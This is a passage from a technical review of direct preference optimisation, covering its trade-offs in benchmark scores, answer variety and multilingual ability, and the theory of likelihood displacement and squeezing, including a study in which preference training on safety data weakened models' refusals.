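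Skipping SFT worked poorly, most clearly in mathematics. The pretrained model often replied to a word problem with a bare answer, even when told to show its working step by step. DPO on 10,000 pairs led it to show some working but did not teach it the required format or improve accuracy much. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT raised scores on GSM8K and similar tests by 15 to 20%.

This is probably because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. A format that both share therefore contributes little, and the model can reduce the loss without learning to write the chosen response. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of the whole demonstration, including its format. Raghavendra and colleagues add that when the reference model rarely reasons in steps, the penalty for moving away from it discourages the change the developer wants. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens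 the penalty, helped slightly. A short round of SFT worked much better because it gave DPO a reference model that already wrote in the right style.

These experiments trained models with fewer than ten billion parameters on one skill at a time, so the best proportions may differ for a large general assistant. In mathematics, the best division of the budget improved only modestly on SFT alone.

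## The case that it trades other abilities for better chat answers

Much of the evidence in favour of the preference stage is averages over many tests, and an average can rise while one ability collapses. The case against the stage rests on results for individual abilities. Studies repeatedly find that scores in school mathematics fall after DPO on general chat data, and that answers become less varied. Only one family of models became much worse after DPO at answering questions in languages other than English, and the evidence of a loss with long documents comes from one developer.

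### Tülu 2 with and without DPO

The Allen Institute's Tülu 2 models allow an unusually clean comparison, because Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) published scores from before and after DPO in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 at three sizes on about 326,000 example answers, then ran three passes of DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
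| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 (+11.2) | 78.9 → 89.5 (+10.6) | 86.6 → 95.1 (+8.5) |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 (−1.9) | 53.2 → 39.7 (−13.5) | 53.6 → 35.8 (−17.8) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.5 → 45.5 (−3.0) | 49.5 → 49.4 (−0.1) | 68.4 → 66.0 (−2.4) |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 (+0.5) | 46.0 → 49.5 (+3.5) | 73.0 → 71.5 (−1.5) |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 (+0.3) | 55.4 → 55.3 (−0.1) | 67.3 → 67.8 (+0.5) |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 36.9 → 40.0 (+3.1) | 49.0 → 48.9 (−0.1) | 68.5 → 68.9 (+0.4) |
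| Toxic answers (lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 (−6.5) | 1.7 → 1.1 (−0.6) | 0.5 → 0.2 (−0.3) |
| Published average | 54.7 → 56.3 (+1.6) | 61.5 → 61.6 (+0.1) | 73.8 → 72.1 (−1.7) |

TydiQA tests whether a model can answer a question from a short passage, in a range of languages. After DPO, the 70B model did worse on it than the 7B model.

Ivison and colleagues wrote in their summary of findings that DPO improved open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities". Their table supports this for knowledge and code but not for other languages, and they report a significant multilingual loss only later in the paper.

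The published average also understates the losses, because it includes AlpacaEval and the share of non-toxic answers. (The published 7B average after DPO looks like a mistake, since the seven scores average 57.1.) On the other five tests, the mean change was −0.2 points at 7B, −2.1 at 13B and −4.2 at 70B. But nearly all of this loss comes from TydiQA. Without it, the mean changes were +0.2, +0.8 and −0.8, so Tülu 2 is strong evidence of a loss on TydiQA but not of a general decline.

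### Question answering in other languages

Ivison and colleagues attributed the model's weaker multilingual performance after DPO to their SFT examples and preference pairs, which were mostly English. They thought DPO had moved the model further from the kind of text it would need to write in other languages, and suggested adding multilingual data to both stages.

Part of the drop on TydiQA came from SFT, before DPO was applied. The pretrained Llama 2 models scored 51.2, 56.5 and 62.6, and SFT lowered those scores by 4.8, 3.3 and 9.0 points. DPO lowered scores by less than SFT did at 7B, but by more at the two larger sizes.

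The scoring may exaggerate the loss on TydiQA. Ivison and colleagues used F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer overlap with those of a short reference answer, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence loses marks. DPO made Tülu 2's AlpacaEval answers 15% longer at 7B, 37% longer at 13B and 40% longer at 70B, and TydiQA scores fell most at the sizes where answers grew most.

A second study makes this suspicion more plausible. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested chat models on TydiQA in nine languages but scored the answers with a trained classifier that agrees well with expert judgements. On this measure, the 7B Tülu 2 model beat the pretrained Llama 2 in most languages after DPO, although its F1 score had been almost seven points lower. The study did not include the 70B model, where the F1 loss was much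 larger.

Zephyr fared worse, declining significantly in six of the nine languages. Starling, a chat model trained with PPO, improved in most of them. Ryan and colleagues compared these models with their pretrained versions, so the results do not isolate the effect of DPO, and their proposed explanation concerns SFT. About 13% of Tülu 2's SFT data was not in English, mostly because of conversations that users had shared online. UltraChat, which Zephyr's developers used, was 99.9% English. Both models were then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, so the preference data cannot explain why Tülu 2 improved and Zephyr declined, though their different pretrained models might.

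On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, none of the chat models got significantly worse in any of the nine languages. This suggests that they could still understand the passages but had trouble writing answers.

SFT also had the larger effect in a test of English dialects, in which a model guesses a secret word from a transcript of two people playing a game. SFT on UltraChat raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed the scores much less, though it gave Zephyr a further significant gain on American English.

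DPO on multilingual preference pairs can improve chat in other languages. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on pairs in six languages. A judge model preferred its answers to the starting model's 67.4% of the time after SFT on the chosen responses, and 71% of the time after SFT followed by DPO. The starting model still translated best, which Aakanksha and colleagues attribute to a lack of translation examples in the training data.

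### Mathematics

The loss researchers report most often is on GSM8K. *SimPO* (2024) introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and it also compares models before and after ordinary DPO on six standard tests. The two "Base" models in the table are pretrained models that the team fine-tuned on UltraChat. The two "Instruct" models could already follow instructions when the team obtained them.

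| Starting model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 → 21.8 | 60.1 → 58.5 | 58.3 → 61.3 | 80.8 → 83.6 | 40.4 → 53.1 | 57.3 → 59.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 → 40.3 | 60.4 → 60.5 | 63.6 → 65.4 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 66.8 → 66.7 | 65.5 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 → 38.7 | 64.9 → 64.3 | 60.2 → 64.4 | 81.4 → 83.9 | 45.3 → 53.5 | 62.3 → 63.5 |
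| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 → 49.8 | 67.1 → 66.9 | 61.0 → 64.0 | 78.6 → 80.8 | 51.7 → 59.0 | 66.9 → 65.9 |

GSM8K scores fell after DPO in all four cases, though only trivially for Mistral-Instruct. The test has 1,319 arithmetic problems, so a fall of six points or more is unlikely to be chance. Scores on HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, rose in all four cases. Chat answers also improved. Mistral-Base's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.4 to 15.1, but its arithmetic became noticeably worse.

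The average rose for three of the four models, but this depends heavily on TruthfulQA. Without that test, the average falls for three of the four, slightly for the Base models and by 2.7 points for Llama-3-Instruct.

Other papers report similar losses. *WPO* (2024) reports GSM8K scores below those of the SFT model in every setting and describes this as an alignment tax. *FocalPO* (2025) reports a higher average after DPO but lower GSM8K and MMLU scores, and *RePO* (2025) reports a fall on GSM8K for its own variant of DPO. These results are not fully independent of those above, because *WPO* and *FocalPO* both use Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct models, as do two of the four earlier cases.

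*SimPO* suggests several possible causes, including the preference data, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat format of the training data and the format of the test. If the format is to blame, some of the lost points come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than from weaker arithmetic. The paper also suggests that the loss function may contribute, because it can widen the margin between two solutions without making the correct one more likely.

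### The 13-benchmark study and other contrary results

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, got the opposite result with nearly the same setup. They took Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, ran DPO on UltraFeedback and tested the model on 13 benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 26.8 to 30.6, its MMLU score fell from 60.9 to 59.9, and most other scores rose or barely changed.

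The two studies used different training settings. Saeidi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, the highest of the three values that the *SimPO* team tried for DPO. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. Saeidi and colleagues also updated the model after every 8 pairs, while the *SimPO* team did so after every 128. Either difference could matter, but neither study shows which one did. The loss can become a gain when such settings change, so it is hard to treat as a fixed effect of DPO.

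In a less favourable result from the same study, Saeidi and colleagues started from a Mistral model that could already follow instructions and trained one copy with SFT on UltraChat and another with DPO on UltraFeedback. The DPO copy was worse at mathematics, scoring 33.6 on GSM8K against 37.7 for the SFT copy. It was no better at chat, scoring 7.51 on MT-Bench against 7.47, a difference well within noise. However, the two copies differed in training data as well as training method.

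They also tried DPO directly on the pretrained model. The resulting model scored 36.0 on GSM8K, higher than with SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, but it was worse at chat than the SFT model. SFT on UltraChat may therefore have limited the model's mathematical ability before DPO began. This seems to conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that skipping SFT hurts mathematics most. A likely reason for the difference is that the test prompts in this study included five worked examples, which showed the model how to lay out a solution.

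Some papers state the loss more firmly than their own results support. *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that DPO harms reasoning. But in its experiments with a Llama model, adding DPO after SFT raised the GSM8K score from 28.5 to 32.9 with 5,000 training examples, and from 27.7 to 36.7 with 10,000. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports that its variant of DPO did not lower GSM8K scores for either Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B.

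Tülu 2's GSM8K results are inconclusive. The scores are all whole or half points, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, too few for changes of one to three points to mean much. The later Olmo 3 models improved greatly at mathematics after DPO on different preference data. The loss on GSM8K is real and has appeared repeatedly, but the clearest cases come from a narrow set of 7B and 8B models trained on UltraFeedback or similar chat data.

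### Long documents

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a model with three billion parameters that accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. After SFT, its developers used anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that they found more stable. Scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat, instruction following and multilingual tasks, but fell on RULER, a test of how well a model finds and uses information in long inputs.

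SmolLM3's developers traced its drop in performance on long inputs mainly to an earlier stage of training on a large collection of reasoning examples. They named the preference data as a further factor, because they had limited each example to 24,000 tokens, which gave the model no practice with its longest inputs at that stage. They did not separate the two effects, and they later recovered the lost performance by merging models. The SmolLM3 result is a reason to test long inputs after preference training, but it is weak evidence that DPO itself harms performance on them.

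### Factual accuracy and calibration

Any losses of knowledge are small. Across the Tülu 2 and *SimPO* comparisons and the first experiment in the 13-benchmark study, adding DPO changed MMLU scores by between −1.6 and +0.5 points. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that models trained with several preference methods scored close to the SFT model on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. But the model chooses among given options in both tests, so they don't measure whether it makes more false statements when it writes freely.

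DPO seems to do better on TruthfulQA. Scores rose by 7 to 13 points for three of the four models in the *SimPO* table, and in the 13-benchmark study the instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 68.2 after DPO, against 49.5 after SFT. However, Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback included prompts from TruthfulQA, so they left the test out of their comparison. Later studies also used UltraFeedback or data derived from it. Unless their versions had removed those prompts, some of the improvement may come from training on the test questions.

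None of these benchmarks measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A model could keep its MMLU score while becoming overconfident, so stable accuracy is not evidence that the model is still well calibrated.

### Variety of answers

Developers often want a model to give different answers to a repeated question. Variety matters in fiction and on contested questions, and it helps on hard problems, where a second attempt is useful only if it differs from the first.

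There is a mathematical reason to expect DPO to reduce variety. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between their rewards is $\log(0.6/0.4)$. Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

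Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely to give A as the other answer. It would therefore give A about 98% of the time when choosing between the two, compared with 60% if $\beta = 1$. In practice, training stops short of this optimum but pushes the model in the same direction.

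*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which both encourages varied answers and holds the model near its reference. Because $\beta$ controls both effects, a developer who lowers it to let the model learn more from preferences also weakens the encouragement to vary. In the paper's experiments, less varied models did worse on difficult questions when they had several attempts.

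In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined how much variety each stage of training removed from the answers of the 7B Olmo 3 models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
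|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |

DPO removed more than a third of the variety that the Instruct model still had after SFT. But SFT removed more than DPO in both versions, and in the Think version little was left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the SFT data, which was written by two models for the Think version but came from a wider range of sources for the Instruct version. The Instruct version's SFT also started from the Think version and restored some of the variety that the Think version had lost.

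The models' answers became more alike in meaning without repeating each other word for word. Their vocabulary stayed at least as varied as before. In creative writing, 16 attempts by the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for 16 attempts by either finished model. Yet a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

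Some of the drop in variety was an improvement, because it came from having fewer wrong answers, which can be wrong in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval but only 38% on MBPP, the test of short Python programs, so much of the drop on MBPP came from making fewer mistakes.

The source of the training answers can matter as much as the method. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), the same three researchers adapted models to new subjects using answers from a larger teacher model. This greatly improved performance on those subjects but made the models' outputs much more uniform.

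*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion by measuring variety only among outputs of sufficient quality. On that measure, models trained with preference methods produced more variety than SFT or pretrained models, mainly because more of their outputs were good enough to count. When the comparison controlled for this advantage, they generally produced more duplicates than SFT models. Preference training can still be an improvement for someone who wants several usable answers from a fixed number of attempts, but someone who already gets usable answers from an SFT model is more likely to notice the repetition.

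## Why the preference loss can destabilise generation

The DPO loss itself may be one of several causes of weaker mathematics and less varied answers. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, both can become less likely during training, and so can most other sensible answers. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make models refuse harmful requests led them to comply more often.

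### The loss depends only on a difference

In the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, training raised the chosen response's log probability from −20 to −18. Training from the same starting point could instead make both the chosen and rejected responses less likely.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 |
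| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −18 | −25 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −24 | −31 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

When both log-probabilities fall, the implicit rewards are $0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4$ and $0.1 \times (-9) = -0.9$, so the margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.474. But the chosen response is about 55 times less likely than under the reference model, since $e^4 \approx 55$.

The gradient contains nothing to prevent this. With respect to the two log probabilities, it is

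$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$$

The gradients of the loss with respect to the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are equal and opposite, so lowering both log probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The reference model affects only the margin $m_\theta$, which sets the size of these gradients, and does not pull the chosen response back towards its original probability.

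The gradient does push the chosen response up, but both responses depend on the same parameters, so the push against the rejected response also affects the chosen one. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

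A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. To first order, and ignoring a positive scale factor, the gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, for example, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3. A small SFT step on the chosen response would change its log-probability by $\|g_w\|^2$, which cannot be negative.

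Direct preference optimisation can reduce the loss while also lowering the average log probability of the chosen responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

Longer training does not correct the problem. Most datasets record a single verdict for each pair, so the chosen response wins 100% of the time. No finite margin fits a 100% preference perfectly, and the loss keeps shrinking as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) points out that the reference model then has no influence on where training would eventually end, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice the model stays near its reference partly because developers stop training early, but Hu and colleagues prove that DPO's equivalence to RLHF can fail under early stopping or other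 limits on training.

They also prove a result that resembles an alignment tax. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, where "ideal" means giving answers in proportion to people's preferences. Under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can bring the model closer to the ideal on the poor prompts without moving it away from the ideal on the good ones. By this definition, a model that always gives the most popular answer falls short of the ideal, so the theorem is better evidence that training reduces the variety of answers than that it harms abilities such as arithmetic.

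### Where the probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out which ones do, starting with the choice of a single next token.

A language model gives every token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step of size one lowers the probability of the last one. Each token's logit rises by that token's current probability, and the last token's logit also falls by 1.

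| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| D (pushed down) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Only A's probability rises. D could lose at most 0.01, so nearly all of A's gain of 0.10 comes from B and C, which the step did not target. B and C became less probable even though their logits rose, because A's logit rose more and probabilities depend on the differences between logits. After two more steps of the same kind, A's probability is about 0.95.

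Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that when training penalises a token in a simple classifier, that token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability, especially when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

The effect depends on how likely the rejected token was before the step. If the same step pushes down A instead of D, the probabilities become about 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012, so all the other tokens become more likely. Squeezing is therefore a particular risk when rejected responses come from other models, because those responses often contain tokens that are unlikely under the model being trained.

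DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, which can cancel the squeezing effect. While the two responses share the same preceding text, the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls and the other logits don't change. But once the responses differ, the model predicts from two different texts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when those texts are dissimilar, although they leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

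They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of these became less likely as DPO continued, while probability shifted to the model's most likely next tokens. The log probability of those tokens, taken at each position in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT raised the log probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90.

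This could explain why some models repeat themselves after DPO. A model that always picks the most likely next token easily falls into a loop, because a phrase that has just appeared often becomes more likely to appear again. Random sampling usually breaks the loop by picking another token. Suppose a loop continues only if the model picks its most likely token ten times in a row. If that token has a probability of 0.70 each time, the loop continues about 3% of the time. This rises to 11% at a probability of 0.80 and 60% at 0.95. Ren and Sutherland suggest this link to repetition, but their evidence is about the probabilities, not how often the models repeated phrases.

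They also tested the explanation by changing the SFT stage. If squeezing is worst when rejected responses are unlikely, making those responses more likely before DPO should help, so they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to a normally trained model's only 47% of the time, as one would expect after training on worse answers. After four passes of DPO, it preferred them 69% of the time. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%. The other responses also lost probability more slowly during DPO.

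By contrast, a long SFT stage on the chosen responses alone concentrated the model's predictions, and the tracked responses then lost probability faster during DPO. The usual order of SFT followed by DPO can therefore make squeezing worse if SFT runs too long.

### Why the push lasts so long

The weighting factor in the gradient, $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, shrinks the update for pairs that the model already separates well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that the model already considers very unlikely. For these "easy negatives", the factor often doesn't shrink the update enough. The paper concludes that these poorly controlled updates cause the problem, not preference optimisation itself.

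The worked example shows how little the factor that scales the gradient can restrain the updates. When both responses lose probability, the rejected one becomes about 8,100 times less likely, but the factor drops only from 0.50 to 0.38. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin would have to reach 4.6 to bring the factor below 0.01, and the ratio between the two responses' probabilities would by then have changed about $10^{20}$-fold.

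Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe the imbalance in another way. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms, and find that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

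In the worked example, the size of this ratio grows from about 7 to about 1,100 as the probabilities of both responses fall. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. The gradient on the chosen response vanishes as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

The ratio overstates the imbalance because training changes probabilities through the logits, and the softmax function scales each push by the probability in question. The pushes on the two log probabilities stay equal and opposite, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one eventually fade away together.

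To test their account, Yan and colleagues trained a small network to choose among ten answers to each of four prompts. Only eight of the answers appeared in the preference pairs. DPO made the chosen answers more likely at first, but with further training their probability fell, and probability moved to the two answers that appeared in no pair. The effects were relatively mild when both the chosen and the rejected answers started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had written them itself.

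In this experiment, probability moved to answers outside the data, whereas Ren and Sutherland saw it concentrate on the most likely tokens. Both can happen in a language model, since a string of its most likely tokens may form an answer that appears in no preference pair. But the two unseen answers in the small network started out unlikely, so squeezing does not explain why they became more likely. They probably did so because no preference pair directly lowered their probability.

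More recent theory treats squeezing as an instability. An SFT step reduces the residual, which is the difference between the model's probabilities and the target, so later steps become smaller. But a step away from a rejected token increases the residual. In the four-token example, the residual's length grows from 1.23 to 1.29 after one such step. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the residual grows fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

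The problem may also extend beyond DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of low-scoring answers but samples new ones from the model at every iteration. The paper proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before an update. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning therefore still lowers the probability of some answers, though it changes which ones.

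### Pairs of similar answers

Squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. When each response is a single token, both tokens follow the same text, so the effect should cancel. Razin and colleagues tested this case by asking models whether they would say a given statement and having them answer with one token. After a pass of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token. They found that chosen responses still lost probability.

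| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

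When the preference was Yes over No, the probability went mostly to other forms of the same word, such as a lower-case "yes", which is harmless. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training, averaged over several runs, and some of the damage was temporary. In OLMo-1B, for example, training the model to prefer No to Never had raised the probability of Yes by 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". When Razin and colleagues skipped SFT, chosen tokens still became less likely, but a token with the opposite meaning became notably more likely in only one of the six cases.

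A language model represents the text so far as a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding, and stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of any token $z$ whose vector $W_z$ points in a similar direction.

Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how mild it is. Let No be $(1, 1)$, Never $(2, -1)$ and Yes $(-1, 1)$. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $h$ by $(1,1) - (2,-1) = (-1, 2)$, towards less negative and milder words. The logit of No rises by 1 and that of Never falls by 4, but the logit of Yes rises by 3. If No, Never and Yes started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the model learns the intended preference for No over Never, but the probability of No falls to about 0.53 and that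 of Yes, the wrong answer, rises to about 0.46.

The geometry is similar in the real models. In all six cases, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's vector than along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular component had a length of 3.14, and the component along the chosen token's vector had a length of 0.16.

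Razin and colleagues then looked for the same failure in safety training. Two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals counted as better. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. One pass of DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on prompts outside the training set.

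For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. For example, before DPO, Llama twice refused, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training. The damage occurred even though the models had written all the responses themselves. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, so a lower rate might have done less harm.

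For longer responses, they developed a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings across all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the earlier condition for the chosen response to become less likely, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. When the score is high, making the rejected response less likely will probably make the chosen one less likely too. The score simplifies the full theory by giving every pair of positions the same weight.

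The score nevertheless predicted well how the probability of chosen responses would change. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses fell in probability, while in the lowest-scoring groups they became more likely. Edit distance, which measures how closely the wording of two texts matches, did not predict the falls.

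The team then filtered the safety data using a length-corrected version of the score. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, fewer than 20 for each model, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when the team kept more. Using fewer pairs also means less training, which could limit the damage but would not explain the improvement. The filter was most likely to keep pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, which made the intended lesson much clearer.

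### When a falling probability is harmless

Chosen responses still became less likely after filtering, even though the models refused more often. The table shows the average change in the log probability of the chosen responses in the safety experiment.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
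| DPO on all pairs, plus an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |

Adding an SFT term to the loss made the chosen responses more likely, but filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. So a fall in the probability of chosen responses is a poor measure of harm on its own. Razin and colleagues call the fall benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

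Successful training should produce some of this fall. A chosen response only has to be better than the other response in its pair, and the model may be able to write a better one. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives them probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. The second answer would be the chosen response if paired with the third, yet its probability should fall from about 0.33 to 0.007.

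The probability of one exact response also matters little in ordinary chat, where there are many good ways to answer. A model can become less likely to give a particular explanation of photosynthesis while becoming more likely to give other good ones. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable, or when a small change reverses the meaning. Refusals are one example, and mathematical solutions may be another, since changing a single digit can make a correct solution wrong. This is consistent with *SimPO*, which suggests that the loss function contributes to lower arithmetic scores. But the safety experiment did not test mathematics, so it cannot show how much of the drop in GSM8K scores is due to this effect.

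### Repeated endings and abrupt stops in Llama 3

Meta had a related problem with Llama 3, which it post-trained in six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO. It noticed that DPO could make the model repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

The developers traced this to special formatting tokens, which mark who is speaking or end a message. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the developers suspected that DPO was training the model to make the same tokens more likely and less likely at once.

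Shared tokens at the start of two responses cause no such conflict because their terms cancel. The terms for the end-of-message token do not cancel, because it follows different text in each response. DPO makes the model more likely to stop after the chosen text and less likely to stop after the rejected text. If the second change generalises too widely, the model may continue after finishing its answer, which would explain the repetition; if the first does, it may stop too soon. This account fits both symptoms, but Meta presented its own explanation as a hypothesis and gave no measurements of how often either fault occurred.

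The developers made two changes to DPO. They left the formatting tokens of both responses out of the loss, so that DPO no longer pushed these tokens in either direction. They also added an SFT term for the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

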